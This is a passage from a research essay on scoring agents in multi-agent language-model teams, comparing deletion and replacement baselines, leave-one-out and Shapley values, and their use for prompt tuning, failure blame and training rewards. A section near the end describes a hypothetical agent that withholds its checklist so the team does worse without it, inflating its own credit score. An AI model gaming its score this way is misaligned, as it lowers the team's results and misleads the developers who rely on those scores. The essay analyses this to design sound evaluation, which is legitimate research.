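The first comparison is informative, because the four methods face the same intervention in the same team. Leave-one-out came out 0.004 below the Shapley value on average with GPT-5.4 and 0.005 below with the other models, which is a small price for the runs it saves. The second comparison mixes the quality of the ranking with the damage that each intervention does. Here are two invented sets of success rates for a team of five, using the same order of agents in both:

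| Agents changed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 60% | 62% | 50% | 30% | 15% | 0% | 36% |
| Replacement | 60% | 62% | 60% | 57% | 54% | 50% | 57% |

The averages differ by 21 points although the rankings are identical. Deletion always ends with an empty team and a success rate of zero, while replacement ends with a team of substitutes. In the experiments with other team models, the summary score averaged 0.21 for deletion, 0.27 for replacement and 0.49 for improved prompts, which are meant to help. Differences like these would appear even if every intervention ranked the agents in the same order.

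Summary scores also depend on how the team is wired. With GPT-5.4, the independent BrowseComp-Plus team solved 4% of its tasks before any changes, while teams with other wirings solved 42 to 49%, so no ranking could raise the independent team's summary score to the level of the others.

A fairer test would use the ranking from one baseline to guide the other intervention. If deletion scores worked as well as replacement scores for choosing which agent should get a cheaper model, the choice of baseline would matter little in practice. Lu and colleagues made a similar comparison for prompt improvements and found that deletion scores led to worse targets, but testing deletion rankings directly on model replacement would be more informative about these two baselines.

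The rankings still suggest that the baseline matters more than the choice between leave-one-out and the Shapley value, at least in teams with an orchestrator. Leave-one-out and Shapley rankings had an average correlation of 0.82 under deletion and 0.62 under replacement with GPT-5.4. Moving the orchestrator from first place to last is enough to lower the correlation to 0.14. In the teams with other models, leave-one-out and the Shapley value chose the same top agent in 39 of 47 cases. The two methods tend to disagree about agents with nearly equal scores, while the orchestrator's scores under the two baselines are often more than 20 points apart.

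### Noise, small teams and a single research group

Random variation could account for many of the replacement effects, which have a median size of 1.2 percentage points, but not for the large deletion effects. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of programming agents and found that a success rate from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they used. Even at temperature zero, the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points.

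Their benchmark has 500 tasks. With the same noise per task, a standard deviation of 1.5 points would rise to about 3.4 points on 100 tasks, and averaging three runs would reduce that to 1.9. A leave-one-out score is the difference between two such averages, so its standard deviation would be about 2.7 points, more than twice the median replacement effect. A Shapley value averages many differences, so its standard deviation would be smaller, about 0.9 points for a team of five under the same assumptions. These estimates are rough, since PlanCraft and WorkBench tasks may be more or less noisy than programming tasks. They suggest that the extra coalitions are useful for measuring small effects, even when they don't change which agent comes first.

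*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports still more noise. Differences between agent configurations explained 46.1% of the variance in scores, and variation between repeat runs of the same configuration accounted for the other 53.9%. The reliability of a single run is therefore 0.46, and averaging three runs would raise it to 0.72 by the standard formula. Lu and colleagues average each run over 100 tasks, which should make their results steadier than these single runs, but their repeated PlanCraft runs still ranked the coalitions somewhat differently.

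The teams in the comparison have four to six agents, few enough to run every coalition. In a larger team, duplicates are probably more common, and deleting any one worker may matter less. An orchestrator with twenty workers might be harder to replace with a weaker model, because it has to read more messages and keep more subtasks apart. These experiments can't test either effect. They also keep roles and communication links fixed, but some newer systems recruit and dismiss agents during a task.

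Nearly all of these numbers come from one research group and one software framework, but Jiang and colleagues provide some independent evidence that the type of intervention changes the ranking. In four workflows, they compared their trace-based scores with the effect of an agent's absence and with the effect of corrupting its output with false statements at three strengths. The average rank correlation with the trace-based scores was 0.81 for absence, 0.61 for weak corruption, and 0.87 for both medium and strong corruption. In the medical workflow, it was 0.67 for absence and 0.87 for strong corruption, perhaps because the other agents could reconstruct a missing message more easily than they could recognize a false one.

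## Which baseline suits which purpose?

If different interventions rank the same agents differently, a developer has to choose an intervention before computing any scores. Lu and colleagues advise choosing the one that matches the change the developer intends to make. This is almost self-evident for cutting one agent, because a leave-one-out score under deletion is the measured effect of cutting that agent. The advice is harder to apply to prompts, failures and training rewards.

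### Improving a prompt

HiveMind rewrites the prompt of the agent with the lowest Shapley value under deletion. But an agent can also score low because a colleague duplicates its work, and then a better prompt may add nothing. In a hypothetical team, deleting the researcher lowers the score by 20 points and deleting the proofreader lowers it by 1. HiveMind's rule would rewrite the proofreader's prompt, which would gain nothing because the writer already proofreads, while a better prompt for the researcher would gain 6 points.

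Lu and colleagues tested this rule against scores that measure the effect of a better prompt directly. They used GEPA, an automatic prompt optimizer, to write a new prompt for every agent, and then computed what the team gained when an agent switched to its new prompt. Each method chose one agent to receive its new prompt. These are the average success rates over benchmarks and wirings:

| Basis for choosing the agent | Success rate |
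|---|---|
| Effect of the better prompt, leave-one-out | 48.0% |
| Effect of the better prompt, Shapley value | 49.1% |
| Effect of deletion, Shapley value (HiveMind's rule) | 44.2% |

The difference was largest on WorkBench, where improving one prompt raised success by 11 points with the matched leave-one-out score and by 4 with HiveMind's rule. It was small and less consistent on BrowseComp-Plus.

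The matched leave-one-out scores took 79% fewer tokens than the matched Shapley values and 12% fewer than HiveMind's rule. The 12% figure compares leave-one-out with a Shapley value, so it doesn't show that testing prompts takes fewer tokens than testing deletions. With leave-one-out for both, deletion took 21 million tokens per wiring on PlanCraft versus 71 million for better prompts, and 6 million versus 19 million on WorkBench. On the other two benchmarks, they took about the same number of tokens.

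Matching also requires a new prompt for every agent before scoring starts. Even a developer who has all the new prompts may do better to use only some of them. On PlanCraft, the team solved 44.2% of tasks with three new prompts and 41.5% with all of them, and three prompts used 25% fewer tokens. On WorkBench, two new prompts produced 15 of the 18 points that the full set did.

HiveMind has to write only one prompt per update. If writing prompts uses the most resources, deletion scores are a defensible way to choose which one to write, since they also led to improvements on average, though smaller ones.

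### Cutting an agent or changing its model

On WorkBench, deleting the agent with the most favourable deletion score raised success and reduced token use. Replacing the models of the one to three agents that had the best replacement scores raised success by 1.5 to 6.5 points, but increased token use by 19 to 73%. A developer who wants to save money therefore needs to choose a metric, as well as a baseline, that fits that goal, such as the value of a run's result minus the cost of the run.

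A leave-one-out score matches only the first cut, and deeper cuts on WorkBench lowered success by 10 to 24 points.

Lu and colleagues also audited MDTeamGPT, a team of medical agents running on GPT-5-mini. One agent triages patients, specialists discuss the case, a lead physician summarizes the discussion, and reviewers check the result for safety and store the reasoning. The researchers replaced one agent's model at a time with Qwen 3.5 (27B) and measured diagnostic accuracy and performance on medical ethics questions.

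The agents ranked in nearly opposite orders on the two metrics. Replacing the specialists' model slightly lowered accuracy but raised the ethics score by 6 points, the largest gain for any role. Replacing the safety reviewer's model lowered accuracy by 1 point and the ethics score by 8. When the researchers then replaced the models of the specialist, triage and reasoning-review agents together, the ethics score rose by 4 points and diagnostic accuracy held steady. Deleting three agents instead lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points and accuracy slightly.

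The comparison is an imperfect test of matching. Each intervention used its own ranking, so the three deleted agents may not be the three whose models changed. In addition, deletion did badly even though deletion scores guided it. A matched score can identify the best agent to delete, but deleting three agents may still be a bad idea.

The effects are also small relative to the number of questions. The ethics test had 200 questions, so 4 points is 8 questions if the score is the share of correct answers. Changing three models raised the score less than changing only the specialists' model, which could be chance or a sign that the changes interfere with one another.

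### Blaming an agent for one failure

After a failure, the useful comparison is with a run in which the mistake is corrected. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* uses this comparison to define a decisive error.

In that 2026 paper, an agent's step is decisive if correcting it would have made the run succeed. The baseline is therefore a competent substitute for the agent, and using a weaker one can change whether the step counts as decisive.

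In a made-up example, a team has an adviser that looks up tax rules and a writer that answers the client. The adviser gives a wrong deadline, the writer repeats it, and the client files late. The blame in the table is the chance that the answer would have been right if a baseline had replaced the adviser's message. The last column compares the adviser with the same baselines over many questions. The team normally answers 75% of these questions correctly.

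| In the adviser's place | Right answer to this question | Blame for this failure | Right answers overall | Adviser's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent model | 90% | 0.90 | 85% | −10 points |
| Another message from the same adviser | 60% | 0.60 | 75% | 0 points |
| Nothing | 30% | 0.30 | 40% | +35 points |
| Weak model | 0% | 0 | 20% | +55 points |

Suppose an adviser agent gives the wrong deadline. A competent model in its place would probably have given the right one, so the adviser is to blame under that baseline. A weak model would have made the same mistake, so using it as the baseline assigns the adviser no blame for the same wrong advice.

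A developer needs the average scores to decide whether to keep the adviser, but they don't show the client what went wrong with one answer. An adviser worth 35 points to the team on average can still have caused this failure, and a low average score is not evidence that an agent caused a particular failure.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses the second row's baseline. It resamples one step from the same agent and measures how the distribution of results shifts. This is good at finding an unusual slip. But if the adviser gives the same wrong deadline every time, resampling changes nothing and the adviser gets no blame.

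A competent substitute creates the opposite problem, because several agents may qualify for blame. Either a correct adviser or a writer who checked the deadline would have saved the client. *Error-Propagation Modeling* follows its benchmark's convention and names the earliest decisive error, here the adviser's. A perfect substitute for almost any agent late in the run could have rescued it. A fairer standard is what a competent agent in that role would have done with the same information, much as courts judge negligence by what a reasonable person would have done.

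Some failures are bad luck. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li and colleagues built a game in which a coin toss decides the payout on one branch, whatever the program does afterwards. Their replay keeps the recorded outcome wherever the situation and action are unchanged, and the last action on that branch gets no credit or blame. Similarly, if the tax office's website had published the wrong deadline, a competent adviser would have repeated it too.

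### Sharing reward during training

Training changes how often an agent writes each possible message, so the baseline that suits it is the agent's own usual behaviour. Other baselines can also work, since Li and colleagues prove that credits computed against any baseline policy push a single program in the same direction, on average, as its total reward does.

The two papers on dividing a team's reward among language-model agents use other baselines. *Who Deserves the Reward?* says it masks one worker at a time, but does not specify exactly what the mask looks like or which messages the team regenerates.

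In a printed example, a planner needs the share of the world's Jews who were Ashkenazi in 1931, and a worker searches and finds 92%. With the worker masked, the planner notes that the tool's response was masked, relies on memory and answers 85%. The worker gets full credit. The planner can therefore tell that information is missing, and it might have answered differently if the worker had seemed to find nothing.

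In another example, the question is which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly points out that no formal parties existed yet, but the benchmark's expected answer is "Democratic-Republican". The planner gives that answer when the worker is masked, so the worker gets negative credit because of an error in the answer key, which changing the baseline wouldn't correct.

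The training method also removes part of the baseline's effect. It runs each question eight times and compares an agent's reward in each run with that agent's average over all eight. If the team fails in all eight runs when a worker is masked, the worker's credit is the team's reward, which every agent receives anyway. Masking adds information only when the masked results differ between runs.

On MuSiQue, a benchmark of multi-step questions, accuracy rose from 47.00% without Shapley credits to 50.76% with credits computed by masking agents, while the time per training batch roughly doubled. The paper doesn't try another baseline, so the result is stronger evidence for giving agents individual credit than for masking.

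*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* lists its baselines more openly but doesn't settle on one of the three. An appendix warns that a weak baseline makes specialists look too valuable and a strong one can hide real contributions. It suggests, as baselines, a database agent that always returns an empty table or a smaller chemistry model in place of a larger one.

Mixing these suggestions would favour the database agent, which only has to do better than an empty table. This matters if the scores determine payments to the agents' owners, but less if each agent learns only from its own scores. The paper reports no experiments.

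For failed runs, the paper drops the Shapley value, because the credits would have to sum to the reward, which is zero. Instead, it looks for the first harmful message and trains the agent to prefer a better one. The baseline is then a competent substitute, as in the blame example.

### When an agent can influence its own baseline

An agent can raise its score by making the team perform worse when it is absent. In an invented example, a reviewer can share its checklist with the coder or keep it private. The reviewer alone and the empty team solve nothing.

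| | Checklist shared | Checklist private |
|---|---|---|
| Coder alone | 70% | 50% |
| Coder and reviewer | 80% | 78% |
| Reviewer's leave-one-out score | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Reviewer's Shapley value | 0.05 | 0.14 |

Keeping the checklist private lowers the team's total by 2 points but nearly triples the reviewer's score on either measure. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* argues that sabotage can't increase an agent's share because it shrinks the total. Here the total does shrink, but the coder's score falls by more than the total does.

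*It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) proves a related result about people who build on one another's work. In it, a creator can produce the same thing in several ways, such as using an existing software library or rewriting it. Suppose the version with the library is worth 1, all of it due to the library's author, and the rewrite is worth 0.01, all of it due to the creator. A rule that distributes the whole value and gives non-contributors nothing awards the creator 0 for the first version and 0.01 for the second, so the creator does best by choosing the rewrite, even though it is worth a hundredth as much.

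The theorem covers every rule that meets those two conditions and is additive across projects, including the Shapley value. It concerns the choice of project rather than baseline, but in both cases an agent's share can rise while the total falls. An equal split among everyone who could contribute removes the conflict, but it doesn't show who contributed more, which is what researchers wanted individual scores to show.

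Comparing the reviewer with its own usual behaviour avoids the problem in this example. Sharing the checklist leads to 80% success and keeping it private leads to 78%, so training favours sharing. If a developer prefers a stand-in, the agent being scored shouldn't be able to write to the stand-in's memory or affect its prompt. A frozen copy of the agent is safe only if the developer doesn't keep updating it, because an agent that performs badly before an update will face an easier comparison afterwards.

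### One fixed baseline for everyone

The argument against matching the baseline to the purpose is that the resulting scores can't be compared. If one laboratory deletes its reviewer and another replaces its reviewer with a smaller model, a reader can't tell from the scores which reviewer is better. Researchers could also choose whichever purpose gives the best-looking scores. A fixed baseline, chosen in advance, holds everyone to the same comparison and lets a company track its agents from month to month.

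A fixed baseline suits benchmarks. CapaBench could rank many models because every module started from the same Llama3-8B default. But the rest of the team can still change. Suppose a reviewer scores 12 points against a frozen model in January and 4 points in June. The reviewer may have become worse, or the coder may have improved and left fewer mistakes to find. To find out which, the company would also have to keep the January coder and run both the January and June reviewers with it.

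Scores from a fixed baseline also don't suit every decision, especially once the frozen model is out of date. A company can use both approaches, keeping one baseline for its records and running a matched comparison when it has a decision to make.

### What to report

A report of agent scores should state:

- **The baseline for each agent.** This includes the model version, the prompt, the tools, and what the other agents receive or hear about the absence. "We removed the agent" is not enough.
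- **The value of the empty team, and whether anyone measured it.** Readers need it to know what total the Shapley values divide.
- **The treatment of non-runnable coalitions.** The report should give their number and assigned value, and repeat the calculation with another plausible value. In the trading example, such a change moved the trader from the worst agent to the best.
- **A second baseline.** If the main scores come from deletion, the check could be a different model in the same role, or the reverse.

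The second baseline doesn't need a full Shapley calculation. In the GPT-5.4 teams of Lu and colleagues, adding leave-one-out scores under replacement to a full set of deletion runs would have raised the cost by 18 to 36%, depending on the benchmark. If both baselines rank the same agent last, a developer has a stronger reason to look at that agent first. If they disagree, the report should print both rankings, because averaging the scores would measure neither the effect of deleting an agent nor the effect of replacing it.

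A report that assigns blame should also state whether anyone ran the alternative or a model only estimated it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) requires an actual run to trace a failure to earlier events.
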